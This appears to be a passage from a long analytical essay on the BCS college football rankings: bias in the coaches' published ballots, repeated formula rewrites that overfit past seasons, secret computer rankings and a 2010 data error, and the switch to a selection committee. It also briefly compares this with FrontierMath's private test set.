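The AP published its ballots every week, so fans knew whom to lobby. Palm describes Texas-based voters who received many e-mails, including a few threats, after ranking California higher. Pressure also came from inside newsrooms. Sports Illustrated's *Inside the AP's Fateful 2004 Decision to Withdraw Its Poll* recounts that a Huntsville Times editor used a front-page column to criticise the paper's reporter for ranking Auburn third.

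On 10 December, Mike Persinger, sports editor of the Charlotte Observer, announced that the paper was giving up its AP vote. On 21 December the AP told the BCS to stop using its poll. According to The Badger Herald, the AP said it had never given permission and that the connection had damaged its reputation and interfered with its agreements with voters.

Roy Kramer, who created the BCS, found the AP's decision to leave the formula puzzling, because the AP objected to making news but kept naming its own champion. But AP votes no longer helped decide which teams got BCS places and the money that came with them. The writers could still be wrong or partisan, but fans had much less reason to threaten them.

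The BCS replaced the AP poll with one run by the market research company Harris Interactive. The new poll's 115 voters included former players, former coaches, administrators and members of the media. The BCS executive Bill Hancock defended them as a broader group than the AP's writers. They didn't have a current coach's direct stake, but some evidently knew less about the teams. The columnist Dan Wetzel, a critic of the BCS, recalled that some voters admitted after the season that they had never seen certain top-ten teams play.

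### What the coaches' ballots revealed

The BCS kept the coaches' poll on condition that the coaches' association publish the last ballots of each regular season. Kotchen and Potoski studied all 363 published from 2005 to 2010. A coach who ranks a team higher than others do may be biased or may be right, so they needed a benchmark for how good each team was. Their first model was

coach's rank = f(computer rank) + effect of the coach's ties to the team + error

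The computer rank was the trimmed average of the six BCS computer rankings. The function f converts it into the rank a typical coach would give, and the next term measures any extra favour a coach shows to certain teams, such as their own.

These computer rankings had no money at stake, but they could still misjudge a whole conference. They ignored scores, which coaches could see, and had few games with which to compare conferences. If the rankings underrated a conference, its coaches would look biased by comparison, even if they ranked its teams correctly.

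The second model deals with this problem by replacing the computer rank with a separate baseline for each team in each season. In effect, it compares coaches who ranked the same team. If the computers had underrated a conference, coaches from other conferences should have noticed too. This version gave the main results:

| Coach's tie to the team | Places higher on the ballot |
|---|---|
| Coach's own team, compared with a team outside the conference | 2.1 |
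| Another team in the coach's conference | 0.7 |
| A team the coach had beaten, compared with one the coach had not played | 0.6 |

The conference effect is about the same in both models. The effect for a coach's own team is 1.6 places in the better-fitting computer model, so the finding of bias holds with either benchmark.

Comparing coaches' ballots shows that they disagree, but not who is right. A coach might rank conference rivals higher because he knows them better, but familiarity alone wouldn't explain why having played a team made no clear difference unless the coach had beaten it. The estimates may also be too low, because they use only teams that a coach placed in the top 25 and so miss cases where a coach left a team off his ballot.

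Kotchen and Potoski also studied 31 cases of teams on the edge of a BCS invitation. For each coach, they estimated how much more his university would receive if one of these teams got the invitation instead of another. An extra $3.3 million to $5 million was associated with the coach ranking that team one place higher.

Almost no coach had that much at stake. In 2009, for example, an invitation for Iowa was worth about $324,000 more to each university in its conference than an invitation for an average rival. At the estimated rate, that would move Iowa less than a tenth of a place on a ballot. The largest sums were at stake when Notre Dame's coach ranked Notre Dame, which had no conference to share the money with, so a few unusual ballots may have strongly influenced the estimate.

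Which teams the coaches favoured is more convincing evidence than the price. Smaller conferences shared the money when one of their teams qualified, and their coaches ranked contenders from any smaller conference 0.8 to 1 place higher. A major conference kept the payment for its own extra team, and its coaches favoured contenders from their own conference but not from other major ones. Loyalty among the smaller conferences could explain part of this, but the pattern closely follows the payment rules. Kotchen and Potoski do not call it corruption, since the coaches may not have been aware of their bias.

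Average bias of this size would seldom decide which of two teams ranked higher. In 2004, Texas's conference had seven voting coaches and California's had five. If each coach had favoured a conference team by 0.7 places, Texas would have gained a net 1.4 points, but California needed about 59 more points in the coaches' poll to catch up. A group of coaches deliberately voting against one rival could lower its points total by much more.

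### Northern Illinois and Oklahoma in 2012

Northern Illinois, from a smaller conference, could claim a BCS place in 2012 by finishing in the top 16 and ahead of a major conference's champion. If it fell short, Oklahoma was in line for the invitation. Lean Blog's *BCS & College Football Coaches Poll Shenanigans* used press reports to collect the ballots of the five voting coaches in the Big 12, Oklahoma's conference.

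| Coach | Oklahoma | Northern Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Bob Stoops (Oklahoma) | 6 | 24 |
| Dana Holgorsen (West Virginia) | 9 | 24 |
| Paul Rhoads (Iowa State) | 6 | 20 |
| Art Briles (Baylor) | 6 | 19 |
| Tommy Tuberville (Texas Tech) | 11 | 16 |
| Poll result | 11 | 16 |

The first four ballots gave Northern Illinois 23 fewer points than if they had all ranked it 16th, which lowered its BCS average by about 0.005. It still qualified and went to the Orange Bowl. Michigan's coach, Brady Hoke, had no direct stake and ranked Northern Illinois 25th, so a low ranking wasn't proof of self-interest. But four coaches from one conference all ranked the team below the consensus, which could earn their conference money, and they knew their ballots would be public.

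### Publishing, trimming and excluding votes

Kotchen and Potoski argue that publishing the ballots reduced bias. They compared the coaches' poll with the computer rankings in the last two weeks of each regular season. The first week's ballots were always secret, and the final week's became public in 2005. From the first week to the final one, the average gap between the poll and the computer rankings narrowed by 0.07 places before the change and by 0.16 places after it. They give no margin of error for the difference, which is less than a tenth of a place. The gap in the final poll was larger after publication began (2.8 places, up from 2.5), though the computer rankings had changed too. The two-place bias towards a coach's own team also comes entirely from ballots that coaches knew would be published.

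Publishing the ballots lets outsiders find suspicious votes, which they couldn't do in 2004. But lobbyists can also use the ballots to see whom to press, as the AP voters learned. Publishing them only after the deciding vote avoids most of that problem. The coaches' association did this from 2005, though critics wanted every week's ballots. In 2010 the association tried to return to full secrecy, but a public backlash stopped it.

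Trimming extreme votes, as the BCS already did with the computer rankings, would not have lifted California past Texas. Removing the six lowest ballots for California while keeping every ballot for Texas would have raised California's BCS average by only 0.0035, about a quarter of the gap. In 2012, dropping the three lowest votes for Northern Illinois would have removed Stoops's and Holgorsen's, but also Hoke's, while Rhoads's and Briles's would still have counted.

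Excluding interested voters addresses the motive more directly. The simplest rule would ban coaches from ranking their own teams. To avoid penalizing teams whose coaches vote, the poll could divide each team's points by the most it could have received from the coaches allowed to rank it. The ban would remove the largest bias in the study, but Stoops could still have ranked Northern Illinois 24th. Banning coaches from ranking any team in their own conference wouldn't have prevented that either, because Northern Illinois played in a different conference from his team.

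A stricter rule would exclude any coach whose conference stood to gain or lose from the result. By Kotchen and Potoski's estimates for 2009, the choice among the five teams competing for invitations affected the income of universities in every conference, though in some by only about $10,000, so this rule would have left almost no coaches to vote. Excluding only coaches whose conferences had more than a set amount at stake would have kept more voters, but someone would have had to choose the amount, and the conferences that owned the formula also received the money.

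## Why the formula was rewritten after each controversy

The conferences that owned the BCS formula rewrote it often in its early years, usually in the summer after a dispute. The table lists the main revisions from 1999 to 2005, including one that changed which teams the big bowls had to invite.

| Complaint | Change | Past result the change would have reversed | Next complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
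| Few people understood how the formula averaged its three computer rankings | 1999: five more computer rankings; each team's worst one dropped | None | In 2000, Florida State finished ahead of Miami, which had beaten it |
| Kansas State finished third in 1998 but missed the BCS games | By 2002: a guaranteed place for any major-conference team in the top four | Kansas State's exclusion in 1998 | In 2004, Texas passed California for fourth place after its coach lobbied voters |
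| Florida State finished ahead of Miami | 2001: quality-win bonus added; margins given less influence; each team's best and worst computer rankings dropped | Miami replaces Florida State in the 2000 title game | In 2001, Nebraska finished ahead of Oregon, second in both polls |
| Nebraska finished ahead of Oregon | 2002: margins banned; bonus limited to wins over top-ten teams | Oregon replaces Nebraska in the 2001 title game | In 2003, USC missed the title game despite leading both polls |
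| USC missed the title game | 2004: schedule, loss and bonus terms dropped; polls given two thirds of the weight | USC replaces Oklahoma in the 2003 title game | In 2004, Auburn won every game and missed the title game |
| Fans pressed AP voters, and coaches voted in secret | 2005: Harris poll replaced the AP poll; coaches' final ballots published | Unknown | In 2008, Oklahoma finished ahead of Texas, which had beaten it |

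The first revision dealt with confusion rather than a disputed pairing. In 1998 a rule called "maximum adjusted deviation" limited the effect of an unusual computer ranking, and Newberry (1999), in *Bowl Championship Series Tweaks Guidelines*, advised readers not to ask how it worked. The revision added five computer rankings, which Roy Kramer, then the BCS chairman, welcomed: "It's always good to get a second, third, fourth or fifth opinion." By December 2000, Sports Illustrated (2000) was calling the computer rankings the main source of that season's controversy. The extra rankings probably weren't to blame, because when a fan blog later applied old versions of the formula to other seasons, the 1998 version also picked Florida State (The National Championship Issue, *BCS Conclusions*, 2006).

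The rule guaranteeing a place to a top-four team did more harm. Palm dates this "Kansas State rule" to 1999, although Newberry reported in July of that year that the organizers had done nothing about Kansas State. USC was the first team to benefit, in 2002. In 2004 the rule led to the contest between Texas and California. Without the rule, the Rose Bowl could have invited California, the team it wanted, even if Texas ranked higher.

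### The quality-win bonus

The bonus for beating highly ranked teams was the most direct attempt to reverse a particular result. It originally ranged from 1.5 points for beating the top-ranked team to 0.1 for beating the 15th, as Rosenblatt (2001) reported in *BCS Tweaks Formula For Choosing Teams For Its Title Game*. In 2000, it would have given Miami 1.4 points for beating second-ranked Florida State, more than four times the gap between the two teams' scores.

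The bonus nearly decided a different race in 2001, when Colorado beat Nebraska and Texas late in the season. Colorado's bonus of 2.3 points was more than the formula's direct penalty for its two losses. Without the bonus, it would have been fourth, 1.85 points behind Nebraska instead of 0.05. BCS Guru's *BCS Review Series* (2013) describes the bonus as a way to make amends for Miami's exclusion and criticizes the organizers for "knee-jerk and piecemeal" fixes. In 2002 the organizers limited the bonus to wins over top-ten teams, which would have cut Colorado's to 1.2 points.

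The organizers also wanted the bonus to encourage harder schedules, but it lasted only three seasons, too short a time to affect games arranged years in advance. Athletic directors couldn't know in advance how much a win would add, because the bonus depended on the opponent's current rank. John Swofford, the BCS coordinator, gave the example of UCLA, which beat Alabama when Alabama was ranked third. By the end of the season Alabama was unranked, and the win would have earned no bonus. According to the National Football Foundation's *2002 Bowl Championship Series Standings* (2002), Ohio State's bonus fell from 0.8 to 0.3 in a week in November 2002 because Washington State, which it had beaten in September, dropped from third to eighth.

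### Judging a formula by the season before

Officials and reporters presented each new formula by saying how it would have changed the last disputed season. The 2001 news reports opened by saying that Miami would have played in the title game instead of Florida State. Swofford said the changes would have come even if Florida State had won that game, according to the Associated Press' *Dunkel, N.Y. Times dropped from computer formula*, but conceded that the issue would have drawn less attention. In 2002, Rosenblatt reported a "good chance" that Oregon would have played Miami if the computers had ignored margins of victory. Palm says the goal in both 2001 and 2002 was to reverse the previous season's result.

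Even this simple test was hard to run. Palm has Oregon second in 2001 under the 2002 formula. The National Championship Issue's *the 2001 Season* (2006) puts Colorado second, 0.01 ahead of Nebraska, with Oregon fourth on 8.41. The blog used the computer rankings as they stood in 2001, when Sagarin and Wolfe still counted margins and each had Oregon seventh. If both had moved Oregon up to third, where most of the margin-free rankings had it, Oregon's total would have been 7.07, which is lower, and therefore better, than the blog's figures for Colorado and Nebraska. Palm is probably right, but an outsider without the private formulas couldn't confirm it.

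The organizers left the formula unchanged after the 2002 season because the top two teams in the polls, Miami and Ohio State, had met for the title. They were the only unbeaten teams from major conferences, so almost any formula would have chosen them, and the season provided very little evidence about how well this one worked.

After 2003 the organizers hired mathematicians from the Art and Science Group to help prevent a repeat, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Officials hope changes lead to true national champion*. This time they replayed all six BCS seasons, a clear improvement. But the replay put Florida State back in the 2000 title game. In 2001 the organizers had promoted a formula because it replaced Florida State with Miami, and in 2004, according to TigerNet, they cited the opposite result in support of another formula.

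### How many formulas would have passed

*Overfitting* means choosing a rule that matches past cases, including their chance details, so closely that it does worse on new ones. It happens easily when there are many possible rules and few cases.

Suppose the organizers face five yes-or-no choices: whether to include a schedule term, include a bonus, count margins, use vote shares instead of poll ranks, and drop extreme computer rankings. That gives 32 possible formulas. If each has an even chance of putting last season's teams in the order the organizers want, about 16 will do so. The organizers can announce any of these as the formula that would have got last season right, but it will still have only an even chance of getting the next disputed season right.

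Testing more seasons helps only if the formulas disagree about them. The National Championship Issue, a post its author kept updating, compared five versions of the formula over the ten seasons from 1998 to 2007. Apart from one gap in the 2007 data, all five gave the same pairing in every season except 2000, 2001 and 2003. The organizers' six-season test in 2004 therefore included only three seasons that could separate the formulas. If the right answer is the top two teams in the polls, the new formula got 2001 and 2003 right and 2000 wrong. A formula with an even chance of being right each season would get at least two of the three right half the time, so about 16 of the 32 formulas would have done at least as well by chance.

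These odds are only a rough guide because real formulas share most of their inputs, so they tend to succeed or fail together. The organizers also had good reason to expect the 2004 version to agree with voters more often, since it gave them more weight. Palm overstates the case in arguing that the earlier fixes backfired because each one reduced the polls' influence. Shrinking the bonus in 2002 increased that influence, and even the original 1998 formula ranks Oklahoma first in The National Championship Issue's *the 2003 Season* (2006).

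Closer agreement with the polls was an achievement if the organizers wanted fewer arguments, but it didn't show whether the polls were right. The blog's author judged the 2004 version the best of the five and found it ironic that this version also came closest to the polls the BCS was supposed to replace.

### Tests that would have told more

Testing a revised formula on past seasons is more useful when it includes the uncontroversial ones, because a fix can make their results worse. In 1999, Florida State and Virginia Tech were both unbeaten and met for the title without much argument. The National Championship Issue's *the 1999 Season* (2006) applies the 2001 formula to that year. Nebraska, with one loss, gets a bonus of 1.3, which more than cancels the loss. Its total is between 6.09 and 6.43, against 6.12 to 6.29 for Virginia Tech (lower is better). The totals are ranges because two computer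 rankings are missing. The author thought Virginia Tech would have stayed ahead, but a bonus designed to fix the problem with the 2000 rankings would have come close to removing an unbeaten team from the 1999 title game.

The organizers could also have used seasons from before 1998, since polls and scores exist for decades of them. The analysts could have run their programs on those seasons, and the organizers could then have chosen a formula using half of them and checked it on the other half.

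Another test is to change some results and recalculate the ranking. Callaghan and colleagues did this with the random walker method, in which imaginary voters side with the winner of a game with probability p. They recalculated the ranking as if the three smaller-conference teams with one loss in 2003 had won every game. With p close to 1, all three reached the top three. In a separate run, Boise State was the only unbeaten team in the country, but it still finished outside the top ten when p was below about 0.86. An organizer who sees that result can decide whether it is acceptable before it happens in a real season.

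Small changes to the formula or its inputs are just as informative. If one changes who plays for the title, the teams are close to tied, even though their scores differ. In 2001 Nebraska led Colorado by 0.05 points, and one place in any of the six computer rankings that counted was worth 0.17. Colorado would have played for the title if one of those six had placed Nebraska one spot lower. The old rule on unusual rankings could matter even more. Judging by the blog's figures, it limited a team's worst computer ranking to 1.5 times the average of the other two. Under the 1998 formula, Oklahoma's three rankings in 2003 would have been 1, 1 and 5. With the rule, the 5 counts as 1.5 and Oklahoma comes first. Without it, the 5 counts in full, Oklahoma is third and USC plays LSU.

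None of these tests works unless the organizers decide beforehand what counts as passing. They could have measured how well the ranking predicts games, how often it places a team below an opponent it beat when both have the same record, or how far one minor result can move the leaders. The blog's author instead chose the criteria after seeing the results, and admitted it. The author excluded 2000 because people disagreed about it, then judged the five versions on 2001 and 2003 alone, by which version's pairings would have caused the fewest complaints.

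### Auburn, the third unbeaten team

Some of the BCS's problems were ordinary design faults. Poll ranks ignored the size of a team's lead in the voting, which the organizers fixed in 2004. Another fault emerged during the 1999 season. The schedule figures included playoff games in the division below, and Virginia Tech had played James Madison, a lower-division team. An early playoff defeat for James Madison could have dropped Virginia Tech out of second place. The organizers sensibly removed those games from the data, but they did it in Thanksgiving week, when everyone could see which contender would benefit. Nebraska then struggled to beat Colorado, and the change did not matter in the end.

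USC, Oklahoma and Auburn all finished the 2004 regular season 12–0, but the title game had only two places. Auburn missed out because it came third in both polls and in the computer average, with a BCS score of 0.933 to Oklahoma's 0.968. Rewriting the formula could not have solved this problem because, as Palm puts it, nobody can write a formula that fits three teams into one game.

The numbers don't support the claim that Auburn missed the 2004 championship game because the schedule term was removed from the formula that year. The claim appears in an article by the Sugar Bowl, where Auburn played instead. The National Championship Issue's *the 2004 Season* (2006) ranks Auburn's schedule 23rd in difficulty, behind USC's at 20th and Oklahoma's at 14th, so restoring the term would have put Auburn further behind both teams. Auburn also finishes third under every older version of the formula,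 trailing Oklahoma by about three points under the 2003 rules.

A different set of voters might have left out a different team. BCS Guru's *BCS Review Series* (2014) points out that Auburn began the season 17th in the AP poll. Auburn also played all three of its non-conference games at home, against Louisiana-Monroe, Louisiana Tech and The Citadel, a lower-division team. If voters were slow to move Auburn up because of where it had started, a better method might have corrected that error. But USC or Oklahoma would then have been the unbeaten team left out of the title game.

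The organizers couldn't have found the problem in the six-season replay, because no earlier BCS season had produced more than two unbeaten major-conference teams, as the Southeast Missourian noted. Altering a few past results would have revealed it at once.

In the Miami Hurricanes' *No. 1 Miami To Play Nebraska In Title Game* in 2001, Nebraska's coach, Frank Solich, said he expected controversy in any year without two clear-cut unbeaten teams. The seasons from 1999 to 2005 fit his view. There were exactly two unbeaten major-conference teams in 1999, 2002 and 2005, and the title pairing caused little dispute in those years. There was one in 2000, one in 2001, none in 2003 and three in 2004, and all four pairings were disputed. The organizers left the formula unchanged from 1999 to 2000 and from 2002 to 2003, and nearly unchanged from 2004 to 2005, yet each of these pairs includes one quiet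 season and one disputed season. These are too few seasons to settle much, but they suggest that the results on the field had more to do with the controversies than the formula did.

### Stern's call for a boycott

After the 2005 season went smoothly, the statistician Hal Stern urged the BCS's analysts to quit (*In Favor of A Quantitative Boycott of the Bowl Championship Series*, 2006). He accepted that experts should usually stay involved in public decisions, but made an exception here for three main reasons.

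The organizers had never said whether the rankings should reward achievement or predict future games, so nobody could call one method best. The six official rankings therefore differed at the end of 2005, placing Auburn anywhere from fifth to 15th.

The organizers also restricted the data. Besides banning scores, they did not let analysts take account of where a game was played.

Stern's last complaint was that broadcasters and journalists ridiculed the computer rankings when they disagreed with the polls, so the rankings could only agree with the polls and make them look more scientific. The baseball analyst Bill James later backed the boycott in Slate and made the same point, writing that whenever the computers differed sharply from the voters, "they fix the computers". James thought the restrictions on data were reason enough to leave. Stern was also concerned that the BCS was keeping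 fans from the playoff most of them wanted.

The first two complaints are hard to answer. The third describes the years up to 2004 well, but later years less accurately. The computer rankings still had a third of the weight, and in 2008 they helped put Oklahoma ahead of Texas.

Stern observed that once the news organizations had withdrawn, the computer analysts were the only outsiders left, since the other participants were coaches and Harris voters nominated by the conferences. Stern counted this as a reason for the analysts to leave too, presumably because their presence made the system look more independent than it was. It is at least as good a reason to stay, because a boycott would have left the choice entirely to people with ties to the teams. No analyst seems to have joined the boycott. Sports Illustrated (2018) counts ten computer rankings over the BCS's 16 years. Four were used only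 briefly, and the six in the 2004 formula stayed to the end.

Defenders of the BCS could also reply that controversy doesn't prove a ranking wrong. When several teams have similar records, any choice of two will anger the supporters of a third, whether a poll, a computer or a committee makes it. Kramer thought the formula could at least be explained. "You don't know why anyone voted the way they did in a subjective poll," he said in 1999. He had a fair point about the formula's arithmetic, but not about the computer programs it used, which were private.

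The organizers eventually stopped rewriting the formula after every dispute. The 2004 version, with the Harris poll in place of the AP poll, lasted through 2013. BCS Guru thinks this stability saved the BCS, because people grudgingly came to accept it. When a formula is fixed, nobody can accuse the organizers of tailoring it to last year's loser. But a fixed formula can still be inaccurate, and BCS Guru suggests that the organizers may have kept this one because they had run out of options short of a playoff.

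By 2008, the organizers had become less willing to change the formula after a controversy. Oklahoma, Texas and Texas Tech each finished that regular season with one loss. Texas had beaten Oklahoma, Texas Tech had beaten Texas, and Oklahoma had beaten Texas Tech. Oklahoma went to the title game, and Texas complained, as Miami had in 2000, that a team it had beaten was chosen over it. The organizers had responded to Miami's complaint by adding the quality-win bonus in 2001, but they left the formula unchanged after Texas's.

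## Secret formulas, undetected errors and outside checking

The BCS published the arithmetic that combined the polls and computer rankings, so anyone could check the final sum. But of the six computer rankings the formula used from 2004 to 2013, outsiders, and even the conferences that ran the BCS, could recalculate only one.

### What each analyst disclosed

All the analysts described their rankings in general terms. The table combines their descriptions with an overview by a Bleacher Report contributor, kelly (2010), in *How They Measure Up*.

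| Ranking | Reported inputs besides wins, losses and opponents | Could an outsider reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Hester | Location, conference strength | No |
| Billingsley | Location, each team's finish the previous season | No |
| Colley | None | Yes |
| Massey | Location, date | No |
| Sagarin | Location | No |
| Wolfe | Location | No |

Colley published every equation so that fans could check the rankings during the season, and complained that many rival systems looked like "black boxes". Callaghan and colleagues found that Billingsley, Massey and Wolfe disclosed much about what went into their formulas, but not enough for anyone to repeat the calculations.

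Wolfe came closest. Wolfe Ratings' *About These Ratings* gives each team a rating π and sets the chance that team i beats team j at

π_i / (π_i + π_j)

A team rated 3 would therefore beat a team rated 1 three times in four. The program picks the ratings that make the season's results as likely as possible. But the formula has no term for location, which Wolfe says the ranking considers. It also gives unbeaten teams infinite ratings, a problem with many models that use only results. Yet Wolfe's list before the 2008 season's bowls puts unbeaten Utah fifth, behind one-loss Florida, so the program must have contained another rule.

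Massey acknowledged that his early description on Massey Ratings omitted many technical details. In Sports Illustrated's *The Computer Poll Uprising* (2018), he said the main differences between the rankings came from "different tweaks and secret ingredients". Billingsley openly defended starting each season from the previous year's rankings, according to Yahoo! Sports' *Death to the BCS*, but outsiders couldn't tell how much that affected his rankings by December.

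People outside the system couldn't even agree on the inputs. Stern wrote in 2006 that the BCS didn't let analysts consider where a game was played, but five of the six descriptions mention location. The 2010 run-through also lists points scored among Massey's inputs, eight years after the ban on margins. This may be a mix-up between his BCS ranking and the one he published separately, which did use scores.

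The analysts had reasons for secrecy unrelated to gaming. Callaghan and colleagues say that most of them guarded their intellectual property, and Sagarin made a living from publishing rankings.

### The missing game of December 2010

On Sunday, 5 December 2010, the BCS released its final standings, with LSU tenth and Boise State 11th. Jerry Palm, who ran a website about the standings and regularly checked Colley's results, then noticed that Colley's data was missing a game, Appalachian State's playoff win over Western Illinois in the division below. On Monday night the BCS issued corrected standings that put Boise State tenth and LSU 11th.

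Burer (2011), in *Robust Rankings for College Football*, quotes Palm's explanation. Colley had ranked LSU ninth and Boise State tenth, and adding the missing game made them switch places. One place in one computer ranking counted for a point out of 100 in the computer component, or 0.0033 in the BCS average. LSU lost that amount and Boise State gained it, and the combined change of 0.0067 was just enough to overcome LSU's lead of 0.0063. The rule that dropped each team's highest and lowest computer scores didn't prevent this, because a score that is off by one place can easily be neither the highest nor the lowest.

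This mistake could not have happened under the method in Colley's original paper, which ignored lower-division games. In 2007 Colley began counting games against lower-division teams, so those teams needed ratings too, and their results could affect LSU and Boise State.

Reports from the time differ on whether Alabama and Nebraska also changed places in the BCS standings and on who found the error. Sports Illustrated's *BCS math error proved minute; the larger problem more troubling* (2010) said they did, but the Associated Press (2010) reported that they moved only in Colley's ranking, which fits Palm's account. The BCS announced that Colley had found the error and didn't mention Palm, but Colley told the Associated Press that Palm had noticed it.

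The correction didn't change any bowl pairing, but a similar mistake elsewhere in the standings could have. Stanford was guaranteed a BCS game that year because it finished fourth. Sports Illustrated pointed out that in fifth place it might have lost its Orange Bowl invitation to Oklahoma State, which would have sold more tickets.

Palm had caught Colley's omissions before. In November 2008, while Oklahoma and Texas were competing for a place in the title game, NBC Sports (2008) reported that Colley had left out two games, Idaho at Hawaii and UC Davis at San Diego. Palm found more errors early in the 2010 season. When a reporter asked about them that October, the BCS's executive director, Bill Hancock, said the analysts checked one another's work "with a fine-tooth comb". After the December error, Hancock promised the commissioners would discuss the problem in the spring. In 2013, Palm was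 still complaining on CBS Sports that the BCS had never validated the rankings or confirmed that the programs did what their authors said.

### Errors nobody could look for

A simple count of known errors would make Colley's ranking look like the least reliable of the six. But the number of errors people find depends on how many there are and on how likely anyone is to notice them:

errors found = errors made × chance of finding each one

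If Colley made five errors and Palm had an 80 percent chance of catching each, Palm would find four on average. If another analyst made 20 errors in a secret program, outsiders might find none of them. In 2010, publication let an outsider locate a small error within a day, but we can't estimate from that case how many errors the other five rankings contained.

Outsiders could notice a problem in a secret ranking only if the results looked absurd. In October 2013 Sagarin replaced the ranking the BCS used with a new one called "Pure Elo". BCS Guru's *BCS Has Computer Issues, But So What?* (2013) reported that it placed seven lower-division teams in the top 25, including Bethune-Cookman at fourth, and ranked Harvard above Notre Dame. A week later Sagarin changed the formula again, and those teams dropped. BCS Guru asked for an explanation and didn't get one. The BCS removed lower-division teams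 before using the list, so Bethune-Cookman couldn't take another team's place, but a program that ranked it fourth might also have misranked the remaining teams.

The change also revived the question of whether Sagarin's previous BCS ranking, "Elo Chess", had really ignored scores. In 2013 that name disappeared from the website, and a list called "Elo Score" appeared, which Sagarin said did use scores. Palm noticed that it looked much like the old one. Both had only two lower-division teams in the top 60, with Eastern Illinois the higher at 38th. Palm suspected that the BCS had been using a ranking based on scores for 11 years. Sagarin replied that the two formulas were different and that no official BCS report had used scores since the 2002 ban. Palm conceded that the evidence was not proof and that only the formulas could settle the question. The BCS had banned the use of scores but had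 no way to check whether the analysts had complied.

Publishing a method also lets outsiders find weaknesses in its design. Burer tested Colley's method on the 2006 to 2011 seasons by reversing the result of one game at a time between teams that had each won less than 30 percent of their games. Such a game should hardly affect the best teams, but on average a single reversal moved the teams in Colley's top 25 by a combined 5.1 places (two neighbours swapping places counts as two). In the worst case, giving Rice a win over Marshall in 2007 moved LSU past Virginia Tech into first place and dropped West Virginia from seventh to 11th. West Virginia had beaten Marshall, so some drop made sense, but Burer thought four places was too many. Burer then designed a version of the method that resists such changes. Burer couldn't test whether the other five rankings were more or less stable.

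### What teams could have done with the formulas

Publishing a formula does harm if it tells those being evaluated how to raise their scores without improving. In college football, that harm would have been small after 2002 because wins were the main input, and a team that knew exactly how a formula counted them would still have had to win.

Opponents were easier to choose, and Colley's equations show how that choice affects a team's rating. Ignoring smaller effects that pass through other teams, each game adds to a team's rating in proportion to its chance of winning plus the opponent's rating. Replacing an opponent rated 0.3 with one rated 0.7 therefore helps on average if it lowers the chance of winning by less than 40 percentage points. To apply this rule, an athletic director would have to guess the opponent's future rating. The rule also encourages harder games, which the BCS wanted.

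If a ranking program gave extra credit for road wins, a university could also have exploited it by playing more away games, but it would have lost income from home games. Credit for conference strength or the previous season's finish was even harder to exploit, because a team couldn't change either through its schedule.

In some cases publication would have discouraged gaming. Colley told universities in his paper that padding the schedule with lower-division teams "contributes absolutely nothing" to a rating. Before the ban, Wolfe's 21-point limit on margins could restrain only coaches who knew about it. Secrecy also didn't stop coaches from trying to raise their computer rankings. Colley writes that rankings based on scores had led teams to run up the score, even though outsiders couldn't see most of those formulas.

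Secrecy therefore hindered checking much more than gaming. A team needs only a rough idea of what raises its score to game a ranking, and Park and Newman's simple method could have provided one, since it agreed closely with the official computer rankings. But an outsider needs the exact formula to find a missing game that moves two teams by one place.

Secrecy also made it easier for an analyst to cheat. Massey once said it would take "a lot of willpower" to refuse a hypothetical $1 million bribe, according to Yahoo! Sports. Nobody has produced evidence that any analyst took money. But the 2010 error showed that moving two teams by one place in one ranking could change the standings, and no outsider could have detected such a change in five of the six rankings.

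Formulas should also be published, even if that doesn't make the rankings more accurate, so that teams can contest a ranking that affects their income. Boise State's president, Bob Kustra, e-mailed other university presidents after the correction, and Arab News quotes his complaint that they let the BCS operate "with no idea of how accurate its rankings are". He was an interested party, but he could not have checked five of the six rankings.

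### Between publication and secrecy

The BCS could have made the rankings easier to check without publishing every formula. The table compares how several arrangements would have handled the missing game and the dispute over Sagarin's use of scores.

| Arrangement | Finds a missing game? | Settles whether a program uses scores? | Reveals the formula to teams? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish each program's list of games | Yes | No | No |
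| Have a trusted body run the programs | Yes, if it checks the data | Yes | No |
| Publish everything after the season | Yes, but too late | Yes, but too late | Yes, for later seasons |
| Publish everything from the start | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first option would have taken almost no effort. Colley's error was in the data, so a public list of the games each ranking program used would have exposed it. The other analysts could have published their own lists without revealing their formulas.

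An outside body could have gone further by running all six programs itself on a single checked file. If the file gave the winner of each game but not the score, the programs could not have used margins, and the BCS would not have had to take the analysts' word that they ignored them. Sports Illustrated wanted conference employees to check the calculations, but they would have been working for the teams being ranked. An accounting firm or a group of university statisticians would have been better.

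Publishing formulas after the season suits a designer who plans to change them every year. The BCS used almost the same formula for a decade, so publishing it after the first season would have revealed it to teams for every later season. An error affecting second place would also have been discovered only after the title game.

Another approach is to publish the method but keep the test data private. Football can't do this, because everyone sees the games, but AI developers can. FrontierMath, which the research organisation Epoch AI introduced in November 2024, tests AI systems on hundreds of difficult, specially written mathematics problems. Epoch explained how the test works and released a few sample problems, but it keeps most of the rest private. AI systems learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, so if the problems and answers were online, a system might memorise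 them in training and raise its score without getting better at mathematics.

This secrecy prevents outsiders from checking FrontierMath as Palm checked Colley's ranking. The public has to rely on Epoch, or someone else with access, to find wrong answers, and has to trust Epoch about who has seen the problems. OpenAI, one of the companies whose systems the benchmark tests, paid for its development, but this funding became public only in December 2024. Epoch later acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. It said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and it arranged to withhold some solutions so that it could check OpenAI's results independently. Protection for the other problems depended on OpenAI keeping its promise.

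## The selection committee that replaced the formula

In June 2002, when the BCS organizers banned margins of victory from the formula, they also considered letting a group of people pick the two title-game teams. Mike Tranghese, the BCS coordinator at the time, told reporters that there had been "genuine interest in a human element" but no consensus. According to UPI, he said that too much was at stake to leave the choice to "a few individuals". Ten years later, the conferences agreed to give the job to a selection committee. It has ranked the teams since 2014 for the College Football Playoff, which replaced the BCS.

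### Why the conferences changed their minds

The BCS formula had always relied on human judgement. In its last years, two thirds of it came from polls in which about 60 coaches and 115 Harris voters filled in separate ballots. In 2002, Tranghese's colleagues had rejected leaving that judgement to a small group, but the selection committee has only 13 members.

Hostility to computers was one reason for the reversal. Grantland's *College Football's War on Math*, a column from 2012, recounts that the conference commissioners dropped the computer rankings, which sportswriters had ridiculed for years, when they designed a four-team playoff. The columnist, Bryan Curtis, agreed that the BCS computer rankings were poor but thought the obvious remedy was to build better ones. Hal Stern, the statistician who had called for a boycott, told Curtis that this would require the organizers to agree on what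 mattered, such as an unbeaten record, the schedule or the margin of victory, and then leave the statisticians alone. The BCS organizers never did either. With a committee, they didn't need to agree, because each member can decide privately what matters.

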